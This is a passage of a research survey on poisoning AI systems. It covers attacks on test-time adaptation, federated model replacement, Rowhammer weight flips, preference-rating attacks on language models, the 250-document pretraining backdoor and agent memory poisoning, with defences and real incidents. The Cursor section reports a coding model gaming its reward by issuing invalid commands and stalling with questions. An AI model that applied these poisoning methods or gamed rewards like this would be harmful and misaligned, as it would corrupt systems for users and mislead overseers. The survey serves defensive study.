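Under attack, TENT did far worse than a model that never adapts, while ROID and CoTTA kept almost all the benefit of adapting. Both use weights averaged over many updates, so a few bad updates have little effect. But on ImageNet-C, a larger benchmark of corrupted photographs, an attacker who used a standard method for making misleading images and concentrated the poison in bursts raised CoTTA's error from 62.51% to 72.39%.

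These attacks make a model worse for everyone, which an operator may notice. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, used adaptation to create something close to a backdoor in a clean model. The attacker submits slightly altered images that shift the batch statistics, to make the model give the attacker's chosen label to any image containing a trigger, which could be a sticker on an object that another user photographs. The attacker knows the original model but not the adaptation method or anyone else's inputs. The attack succeeded 67% to 97% of the time, depending on the benchmark, trigger and method.

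Averaged weights helped here too, limiting the attack's success rate against CoTTA to about 13%. But when the attacker also blurred, cropped or flipped the poisoned images, the rate rose to about 41%, without any further adjustment to the defence. Replacing the batch mean with a median still left a success rate of about 80%. Discarding inputs with uncertain predictions also failed, because the model was more confident about the poisoned images than about ordinary ones.

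The claim that the attack is stealthy is only partly true. The mix of predicted classes stayed close to normal, so a monitor that tracks how often each class is predicted would probably miss the attack. Nguyen and Nguyen also measured changes in how confident the model was and in how consistently it classified altered copies of the same image. On both measures, the attack was about as conspicuous as a version not designed to be stealthy. They didn't test a monitor based on these measures.

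The attack works only if the attacker's images and the victim's are in the same batch. A service could prevent this by calculating the statistics separately for each customer, but small customers would then have little data to adapt with.

### Updates to a shared model

Users also depend on each other in federated learning. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) presents an attack on federated systems that adapt to each participant's inputs at test time. In ordinary federated learning, an attacker doesn't need to manipulate inputs, because a participant can send any model update.

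At the start of a round, the server sends the current parameters $G$ to $K$ participants. Participant $i$ trains on local data, arrives at parameters $L_i$ and returns the difference. The simplest server averages the differences:

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(L_i - G).$$

*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, gives every participant equal weight so that nobody can gain influence by claiming to have more data. But an attacker can compensate for the averaging by sending a larger update. If the attacker wants the shared model to have parameters $X$ and sends $K(X - G)$ instead of $X - G$, the factor $K$ cancels and the result is

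$$G_{\text{new}} = X + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{honest}}(L_i - G).$$

When the model has almost finished learning, the honest participants' changes are small and partly cancel out, so the new model is close to $X$. Suppose one parameter is 2.0, the attacker wants 3.0, and ten participants take part. The attacker multiplies the wanted change of 1.0 by a factor of ten and sends +10. If the nine others each send +0.1, the average change is 1.09 and the parameter ends at 3.09. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) found that the honest changes didn't fully cancel in practice, so it treated the factor as a setting to tune between 1 and the number of participants.

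Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues introduced this attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) and called it model replacement. The attacker trains a model that does the normal task well but also contains a backdoor, for example one that classifies cars with a racing stripe as birds. A single attacker in a single round raised the shared model's accuracy on the backdoor task to 100%. In a next-word prediction system with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers were enough to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task. Reaching the same accuracy took 400 attackers when they could only poison their own training data.

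The server may not be able to inspect individual updates. These can reveal private data, so many systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the combined update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects inspection and trains the model with a penalty for looking unusual. The resulting models evaded fairly sophisticated detectors.

Limiting the size of every update is a simple countermeasure, which *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes as necessary against model replacement. If the limit is $C$ and there are $K$ participants, one attacker can move the average by at most $C/K$ per round. With ten participants and a limit of 0.5, moving the model by a distance of 1 takes at least 20 rounds, even if the other participants' updates don't counteract the attacker's. The limit therefore forces the attacker to replace the model gradually, much as in the boiling-frog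 attacks on anomaly detectors. Servers can also combine updates with a more robust method than averaging.

### Why backdoors fade, and why some last

Once the attacker stops, only honest participants train the model. Their data don't contain the trigger, so their updates weaken the backdoor only indirectly, by changing weights it uses. *SPA* (2025) likewise attributes the decline of ordinary backdoors to dilution, in which honest updates gradually outweigh the unusual updates that a backdoor produces when it conflicts with the normal task. To slow this decline, Bagdasaryan and colleagues advise using a lower learning rate when training the malicious model, since large steps make the backdoor fade from the shared model sooner.

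More recent attacks are designed to avoid conflict with the normal task. The method in *SPA* makes the network's internal representation of images with the trigger resemble that of the target class. In a test where the server used no defence, three malicious participants were active from round 2,000 to round 2,100. Afterwards, the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time for about 900 rounds, almost until the experiment ended.

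*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested whether backdoors persist with a defence in place. The attackers took part in the first 400 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 and then left. Backdoors from two older attacks, BadNets and Neurotoxin, gradually weakened, while one with a trigger optimised to stay separate from the normal task remained strong. In *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025), 60% of the attacker's examples were correctly labelled and 40% contained the backdoor. In half of the scenarios where attackers took part continuously for 300 rounds, the backdoor still worked more than half of the time 600 rounds later. Its success rate fell below 35% in only two scenarios.

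How long an attack stays effective also depends on how the server combines updates. With a single malicious participant, the attack in *DOPA* (2025) succeeded almost every time over 2,000 rounds under several common defences. Under trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values for each parameter before averaging, it remained effective for at most 1,200 rounds. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies federated surveillance systems, found that persistence is nonlinear and depends on the threshold used to measure it. A backdoor's success rate can fall and then level off, so an operator who sees it weaken can't assume that it will disappear.

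These figures aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different data, defences and numbers of attackers. Researchers who propose a new attack also have a reason to choose conditions in which it lasts. Still, the results fit those for persistent backdoors in continual learning, where a backdoor survived if later training barely changed the weights it relied on.

### Altering stored weights and settings

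Someone with write access to a model file can change any parameter directly. An attacker may also be able to change parameters without modifying the file, by causing errors in the memory of the machine that runs the model. The best-known method, Rowhammer, exploits the way memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. Accessing one row very frequently can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse.

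The damage from a flipped bit depends on the bit's position. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, and ten for the remaining digits. For a weight of 0.05, flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00003, and flipping the sign bit gives −0.05. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies the weight by 65,536, to about 3,277. Weights stored as 8-bit integers are less exposed to such large changes, since no single flip can take them outside a fixed range. *ROBBIN* (2026) describes the same differences between bits.

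*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of Rowhammer on a separate graphics processor, the hardware on which most AI models run. The attack produced eight bit flips across four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000. Flipping the highest exponent bit of one weight lowered the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

The attacker needs considerable access. Attacker and victim must share a GPU, which can happen when a cloud provider divides the GPU's time between customers, and the victim's weights must be in a vulnerable part of memory. The attacker needs to run ordinary programs on the GPU but doesn't need administrator rights. The memory's error correction must also be off. Lin and colleagues note that some cloud providers let customers turn it off, and that leaving it on can slow the GPU and reduce its usable memory. They didn't test the attack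 with error correction on.

An accuracy loss of that size is easy to notice, but a backdoor is harder to spot. According to *BridgeHammer* (2026), researchers have shown that flipping a single bit of a 32-bit weight can be enough to install a backdoor in some models. However, each memory chip has its own vulnerable cells, so the attacker may not be able to flip the chosen bit, and hammering may flip others as well. *ROBBIN* points out that a backdoor designed without regard for the particular chip is therefore hard to carry out in practice.

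Reloading the original file would undo a bit flip in memory if the model doesn't learn. A system that keeps learning may save its current parameters after an update and build the next version from them, so the error could become permanent.

An attacker with access to the training pipeline could change training settings instead of the model's weights. DUA normally gives a new image a weight of at least 0.005. Raising this minimum to 0.1 would make each later image, including any from the attacker, count up to 20 times as much. With elastic weight consolidation, setting $\lambda$ to zero would remove the protection against forgetting, so training on ordinary new data would damage what the model had already learned. These examples don't show how often attackers get such access. In federated learning, a malicious participant doesn't need to break in, because participants control their own training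 settings and, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed, existing systems didn't verify that they had trained correctly.

Tampering is easier to detect in a model with fixed parameters. The operator can compute a digital fingerprint of the file at release and compare it later, and any difference means that something is wrong. In a continuously learning model, every legitimate update also changes the fingerprint. The operator could sign each saved version and check that it stays the same until the next update, but a model that adapts to every batch leaves almost no time between updates for this check. Comparing the weights helps little if the attacker's change is small. In Guo and colleagues' continual-learning experiment, legitimate training changed the weights of randomly chosen neurons considerably, so a small extra change in a few of them would not stand out.

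### Poisoned data that imitate direct tampering

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, June 2026) connects direct tampering with data poisoning. The attack targets world models, which predict the results of actions taken by an agent, such as a robot. The agent uses these predictions to compare possible plans and carries out the first step of the best one. In the experiments, a developer trains the model on a million clean observations and later updates it with 5,000 from the deployed agent. Each observation records a state, an action and the resulting state. The attacker can change the resulting state in 10% of the new observations, for instance by breaking into the service that stores the logs.

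The attack has two stages:

1. Find harmful parameters that lead the agent to choose bad plans, while keeping the model's predictions close to reality.
2. Alter the recorded outcomes so that training on them moves the original model towards those parameters.

In the second stage, the attacker calculates the gradient that would lead to the harmful parameters and adjusts the poisoned outcomes until their gradient points in a similar direction. A second term in the attack keeps each alteration about as large as the model's normal prediction errors. PACOL uses the same gradient-matching principle to make a network forget.

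Hu and colleagues also installed the harmful parameters directly for comparison. The table gives the average total reward, with the model's relative prediction error in brackets.

| Task | Clean model | Parameters overwritten | Data poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 (9.2%) | 307 (17.4%) | 775 (11.0%) |
| Dog running | 637 (5.2%) | 270 (8.1%) | 478 (6.4%) |
| Cheetah running | 838 (2.6%) | 389 (10.4%) | 806 (3.6%) |
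| Robot arm playing soccer | 1,724 (3.3%) | 1,555 (8.3%) | 1,479 (6.4%) |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 1,784 (8.0%) | 1,464 (15.0%) | 1,641 (17.1%) |

The poisoned data reproduced the direct change to the parameters only roughly. It caused about a sixth as much loss in reward as overwriting the parameters did for the walking humanoid, and a little over two fifths as much for the running dog. In the soccer task, it did more harm than overwriting. In the pushing task, random alterations to the same share of the data lowered the reward to 1,476, further than the optimised poison did. The settings in these tests favoured stealth over damage, and the attacker knew the model's architecture and weights.

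Checking the data before training barely helped at these settings. On the pushing task, a detector that accumulated prediction errors over time scored 0.509, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.864 against a more aggressive version of the attack. A training method that discards the observations with the largest prediction errors made the damage worse for the walking humanoid, possibly because it removed clean observations and kept poisoned ones.

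The updated model did show signs of the attack. Its prediction error rose in all five tasks and more than doubled in the pushing task, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that a poisoned model is indistinguishable from a clean one. However, natural drift would also raise the error, and the operator can measure the error only by comparing predictions with what happens. By then the agent may already be acting on bad plans.

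Checking a signature on the saved file would detect parameters overwritten between updates, but a poisoned model would pass the check because the operator's own training process produced it. Screening the incoming data could catch clumsy poisoning but would miss overwritten parameters, since that attack involves no data.

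## Are language models that learn from their users exposed?

People who use a chatbot or coding assistant may be supplying some of the data that trains its next version. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed during a conversation, but the service changes over time because developers release new versions and many assistants keep notes from earlier conversations.

### How deployed language models change

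Pretraining uses the most data and happens least often. The developer trains a new model on a vast collection of text, much of it from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page may contribute. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It usually includes preference training, which adjusts the model to people's ratings. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists both stages, along with continued improvement after deployment.

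According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. Even then, if a user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* says the company may train on chats from personal accounts with its assistant, Claude, if the user allows it, and also on conversations that the user rates. Both companies exclude business customers' data by default, but OpenAI lets organisations opt in, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* makes an exception for feedback that customers submit. These policies don't show how much of the permitted data the companies actually use for training.

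Cursor, a code editor with AI features, learns from its users far more often. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trains this model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its actions earn a higher average reward. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. They note that most other developers release a new model only every few months.

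In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model learns to show suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain piece of bad code 20% of the time. The expected reward is then −0.05, and the model learns not to suggest it. If a share $v$ of the people who see it are attackers who always accept, the acceptance rate is $0.2 + 0.8v$, which exceeds 25% once $v$ is above 6.25%. Nobody could easily supply 6% of Tab's total traffic, but an attacker might reach that share among the few people who use an obscure software library. The real reward is more complicated, and Jackson and colleagues don't discuss malicious users.

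Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. They also found that the model exploited flaws in the reward. At first the training data left out any attempt that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Neither case involved an attacker, but someone who understood such a flaw could exploit it deliberately.

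Cursor's data policy of May 2026, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026), allows training on a user's prompts and editor actions if the user turns off privacy mode. An attacker could therefore make their own data eligible for training by changing that setting.

A service's answers can also change without any training. Many assistants store notes about a user, such as their job or preferred writing style, and add the relevant ones to the model's input in later sessions. ChatGPT has had such a memory since 2024. A false note can alter the answers as effectively as a change to the model's parameters, though usually only for people whose sessions use that memory.

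### How one user's ratings can reach everyone

Preference training seems hard to abuse because users can rate only what the model writes. They can't put words into its mouth, and one person's ratings make up a tiny part of the total. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, present an attack that gets around the first obstacle and, in their experiments, partly around the second. The attacker is an ordinary user and proceeds in four steps:

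1. Choose a question and the false answer that other users should receive.
2. Give the model both the true and the false answer and have it pick one at random.
3. Rate the false answer up whenever it appears, and the true one down.
4. Wait until the developer uses the rated conversations for preference training.

All users share the same parameters, so the training can make the false answer more likely even for someone who asks the question normally. The attack works better if the attacker adds the target question to the request, because the model then learns to connect the false answer with that question.

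The random choice matters because a rating can only reinforce an answer that the model gives. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability $p$. Each positive rating pushes the odds towards the false answer by an amount proportional to $1-p$, since there is little left to gain when $p$ is close to 1. The attacker can give that rating in a share $p$ of conversations, so the average push per conversation is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%, so the random choice makes each conversation about 25 times as useful to the attacker.

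The main experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that can train on a simple thumbs up or down. For a rating $f$ of 1 or −1, it minimises

$$1 - \sigma\bigl(f\beta\,(r - z_0)\bigr), \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $r$ measures how much more likely the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ has become since training began, $z_0$ measures how far the whole model has moved, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that flattens out for large values. The flattening is supposed to keep the model from moving too far, but it sets in slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the experiments, and $z_0$ still near zero, a rating pushes the model almost as hard after the false answer has doubled in probability as one did at the start.

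Hillel and colleagues first checked whether models comply with the request for a random choice. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, 46.67%. Zephyr-7B, another small model, included the false answer in 68% of its responses, often with extra text. The researchers then trained Zephyr on 2,000 simulated ratings, 200 of them malicious and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. At GPT-5's rate, an attacker would need about 465 conversations to collect 200 false answers.

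The researchers tested the trained model with pairs of answers, one true and one false, and with open questions. The table shows how often the model chose or produced the planted content after 200 malicious ratings.

| Planted content | Choice between two answers | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51%, or 65% with the target question added (5% before) | ordinary answers |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | ordinary answers |
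| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

The results for two answers overstate the attack's success. A model that picks at random would choose the false answer half the time, so 51% means that the model lost its preference for the truth, not that it adopted the falsehood. For facts and news, the attack also failed on open questions at all the usual volumes, including 2,000 malicious ratings out of 5,000. When 5,000 out of 10,000 ratings were malicious, the model produced the false content in 16% of its answers, but an ordinary user could hardly supply half of a service's ratings.

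Insecure code is the more worrying result because it appeared in normal use. The planted code connects to a financial website without checking the site's certificate, which could let an attacker intercept the data. The program still works, so a programmer may not notice. Hillel and colleagues suggest that code was easier to influence because the model could already write it both ways and only had to become more likely to write the insecure version, whereas a false fact has to displace what the model has learned.

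The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. For financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract the malicious ones. The model's general ability barely changed, so standard benchmarks would probably not reveal the attack.

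The attack may depend on the training method more than Hillel and colleagues claim. They repeated it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and call the effects comparable. But they report 11% for the choice between two answers and 5% for open questions, far below the figures for KTO.

### What a real service would change

These experiments used simulated ratings and trained models with about seven billion parameters. A commercial service has much more data and can filter it. Requests for a random choice between two prepared answers are unusual, so a filter could flag them, though an attacker could vary the wording. Hundreds of ratings on one obscure subject would also stand out if the developer grouped ratings by topic or account.

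Privacy rules can make it harder to group ratings by account. Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. A limit on ratings per account would have to apply before that link is removed. The long storage period also means malicious ratings could enter training years after an attacker submits them.

Large services may train on only some of their ratings. If a developer uses a random 1%, an attacker who needs 200 ratings in the training set has to submit about 20,000. Whether 200 would be enough among millions of ordinary ratings is unknown, because the experiments stopped at 10,000. A developer may also combine ratings with other signals. Even without an attacker, ratings can shift a model in unwanted ways, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

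A developer could have a strong language model check whether each rating is reasonable. This would easily catch a report of a stock market crash that never happened, but it works less well for subtle mistakes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise flawed answers with and without a user's comment. For cases where only the revision with the comment fixed the problem, they asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. On real conversations, it chose the corrected answer in only 34% to 54% of these cases. A filter that follows the checking model over the user would reject some of the most useful corrections.

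That study included no malicious feedback. Its figures for real conversations are uncertain because they rely on another model's judgments of which revisions had fixed the problem, and those judgments agreed only weakly with human annotators'. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did show that a model can identify comments that express personal taste, such as a request to make a recipe vegan. Filtering out such comments wouldn't stop someone from planting a false claim about the world, because that kind of claim appears to apply to all users.

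### The 250-document backdoor

Web pages reach a model through pretraining, which uses an enormous amount of clean text. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, so larger models, which train on more of it, would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

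The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Counting extra runs with half or twice the usual amount of text, the researchers trained 72 models.

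Gibberish was detected by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as if each token were picked at random from 50 equally likely ones. The attack counted as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200.

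Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the effect had depended on this percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Attackers who controlled only a small share of the traffic achieved little against the centroid detector, because ordinary traffic kept pulling the centre back. Ordinary text does not undo this backdoor in the same way, because it almost never contains the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

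Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor. They trained Pythia 6.9B, a half-trained open model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model had to see more of them when many fell into the same batch, possibly because it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

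In a further test, the researchers used poisoned fine-tuning data to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Developers often hire outside contractors for fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, so an attacker might gain access by posing as one.

The main result has limits. Gibberish is only a nuisance, and Anthropic notes that earlier studies found more harmful behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code, harder to implant. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant for much larger ones. The researchers also placed the documents directly in the training data. A real attacker has to publish them where a developer will collect them, and the quality filters that developers apply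 to web text could easily catch pages of random tokens. Anthropic considers access to the training data a greater obstacle for attackers than the number of documents. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that suggests such access is possible. It found that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset.

### Repeated retraining and the persistence of backdoors

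If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, growing datasets don't protect later versions of a model. Suppose an attacker publishes 100 poisoned pages a year, and a developer trains a new model from scratch each year on everything collected so far. The first model would see 100 poisoned documents, too few to work in the experiments, but the third would see 300. The third year's pages would look no different from the first year's. The developer could prevent this buildup by removing the pages, but only if someone discovers them.

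Many updates start from existing parameters instead, and further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier training. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three such cases, the researchers drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. Backdoors in image models that learn task after task also fade unless they rely on weights that later training does not change.

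The models with the 250-document backdoor never went through the post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues call earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive that step inconclusive. A 2024 study found that gibberish backdoors survived both fine-tuning and preference training, but its larger models had been trained on less text than usual for their size. Another study found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but it had planted them after pretraining. The experiments therefore show that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, but not whether users of a finished product would ever encounter it. An attacker who can add new pages before each update has less need for a backdoor that survives.

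### Poisoned memories

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching records or sending messages. Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in the stored notes that an agent reads in later sessions. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but the harm can be as delayed as with a backdoor.

An attacker first has to get the false material into the memory. An agent may save a summary after each task, and if the task involved a document or web page that the attacker wrote, the summary can include some of that text. In other systems, all users share one memory of past cases, so an attacker can add to it through ordinary requests.

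The note then lies dormant until a related request comes up. To find relevant notes, the system typically converts the request and every note into lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent their meaning. It compares the request's vector $q$ with each note's vector $m$, for example by

$$s(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert m \rVert},$$

and adds the few notes with the highest scores to the model's input. A false note about one supplier's bank details would have no effect on hundreds of other requests and then appear when someone asks the agent to pay that supplier. In this respect the subject of the request works like a trigger, except that the victim supplies it without knowing.

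*A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on agents that save past requests with their reasoning and later use similar cases as examples. The attacker had no direct access to the memory, but sent requests that led the agent to write a false step into its own reasoning, such as replacing one patient's record number with another's. The attacker gradually shortened these requests until the stored cases resembled ordinary ones. When another user asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved those cases and could follow them to the wrong record. The attacker got the false reasoning into memory more than 95% of the time, and in most tests it misled the agent in more than 70% of the victims' requests.

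The set-up favoured the attacker because it required a memory shared between users, whereas a personal assistant normally keeps each user's notes apart. Genuine notes also weaken the attack by competing with planted ones for retrieval. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the attack on agents that search health records and found it far less effective when the memory already held legitimate cases. Suppose an agent retrieves four notes on a subject. If its memory holds only ten planted notes on that subject, all four will be false. If it also holds 20 genuine notes that match equally well, on average only 1.3 of the four will be false, and the model can detect that they conflict with the others. Agents are therefore easier to mislead when they are new or rarely used, or when the subject seldom comes up.

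False text can also mislead an agent that keeps no memory between sessions. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that search the web and write reports. They found that these agents often rely on the same few pages from sites like Reddit and Wikipedia, which anyone can edit or comment on. In simulated searches, adding as few as 13 words to one page could get an attacker's chosen product or company mentioned in a report. The agents received the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs, and when they did, 38% to 51% of their reports mentioned what the attacker wanted to promote. This implies that the attack succeeded in very roughly 20% to 40% of all runs.

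Removing the comment ends that attack, because the agent searches again for every report. But if an agent saves its conclusions for future sessions, the false claim can outlast the page it came from. Replacing the language model with a newer version wouldn't help, since the new model would read the same notes. An operator who finds a false note can delete it, but must also delete any later notes the agent based on it. Removing a false belief from a model's parameters usually takes more training. If the developer trains the model on conversations in which the agent relied on the false note, the model may learn the false claim, and deleting the note will no longer remove it.

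## Has it happened to systems in use?

The evidence from working systems is much thinner than the evidence from experiments. Reports also tend to call an incident "poisoning" when nobody has shown that a model learned anything from it. A confirmed case would have to pass three tests:

- Intent: someone supplied the material in order to mislead the system.
- Learning: the material changed the system itself, whether its parameters, its detection rules or its stored notes.
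- Harm: that change caused the damage, which would not have happened if the system had processed the material and stayed the same.

| Case | Intent | Learning | Harm from the learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPFile spam filter, 2004 | demonstration by its author | no | no |
| Microsoft's antivirus program, 2013 | very likely, culprit unknown | yes, in a broad sense | yes |
| Tay chatbot, 2016 | yes | unproven | mostly no |
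| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | yes | unknown | unknown |
| Ransomware samples on VirusTotal, 2020 | unclear | likely | none reported |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | no | yes | yes |
| Memories of AI assistants, 2026 | yes | unproven for real users | none measured |

The antivirus case of 2013 comes closest to passing all three.

### Spam filters

In 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source Bayesian filter POPFile, gave a talk at a spam conference at MIT on how to beat such filters. According to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times and added a fixed number of random words to each copy. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the best words to add.

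Experiments like this were called Bayesian poisoning, but here only the attacker's filter learned. The added words worked because the target filter already associated them with legitimate mail, so this was evasion rather than poisoning. The attack also depended on feedback, which Graham-Cumming got from his own inbox. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) later described how a single word could "blind" the filter, but that was also a demonstration.

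Spammers have tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter through its training data. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes from his experience at Google that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind.

The intent is clear, but Bursztein doesn't report whether any of these campaigns changed the filter or let more spam through. Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system and other signals, so a shift in one classifier may not change where a message ends up. Vassilev and colleagues list Gmail among the known poisoning incidents, but Bursztein's account supports only the claim that people have tried to poison it. The laboratory attack on SpamBayes doesn't settle whether they succeeded, because it made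 the filter block legitimate mail, whereas these spammers wanted Gmail's filter to let their own messages through.

Feedback can also do damage even when no model learns from it, just by lowering an average rating. Bursztein recounts that in 2017 a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores.

### Altered files and antivirus programs

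Antivirus companies share suspicious files and their verdicts on them because no company can examine every new program. In January 2010, the Russian company Kaspersky presented an experiment in which it had sent ten harmless files to the scanning service VirusTotal and falsely reported them as malicious. Within about ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging them. In a statement quoted in HotHardware's *Kaspersky Categorically Denies Report That It Sabotaged Competing Antivirus Software*, Kaspersky said it wanted to draw attention to products that block files only because other vendors do.

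Its competitor Dr.Web ran a similar experiment without false labels. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent testing laboratories slightly modified clean files and said they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all products did. Both experiments show that a wrong verdict could spread through the industry, but not that it spread by training, since a company could simply copy a rival's verdicts.

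In 2015, two anonymous former Kaspersky employees made a more serious accusation in a Reuters report, which iTnews ran as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. They alleged that the company had secretly sabotaged its competitors for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said engineers took a common, important file, added malicious code and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal. If the altered file looked enough like the original, a competitor's product might start blocking the original too. Kaspersky strongly denied this and said it had been a victim itself in November 2012, when an unknown party led it to misclassify files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

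Someone did carry out attacks like these. In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that the company's antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's anti-malware research, took about six hours to find the cause. Someone had inserted bad code into a legitimate file, and Microsoft had classified the altered file as malicious. The program then blocked the real printer code because it looked similar. Over the following months, Batchelder's team found thousands of good files that had been altered to look malicious. He told his staff not to look for the culprit, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case.

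Thousands of altered files are hard to explain without intent. The altered file changed what Microsoft's program treated as dangerous, which disabled harmless software on customers' computers. However, it is unclear from Batchelder's account whether a trained model, a fixed similarity rule or an analyst's decision linked the altered file to the harmless software. The case shows that false examples have damaged a security product that keeps updating, but it may not involve machine learning in the narrower sense.

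Other antivirus companies had related problems. Avast found a wide range of altered network drivers, and its chief operating officer suspected malware writers who wanted to have some fun with the industry. AVG's former technology chief said that bad samples arrived in waves, usually four times a year for about four years, until early 2013. He credited special filters and a better detection engine with ending the problem.

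A later case, more often cited as an attack on machine learning, appears in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. According to the copy in PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays. Many samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time. They all had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had used a tool called metame, which rewrites a program's code, to turn one original into many variants.

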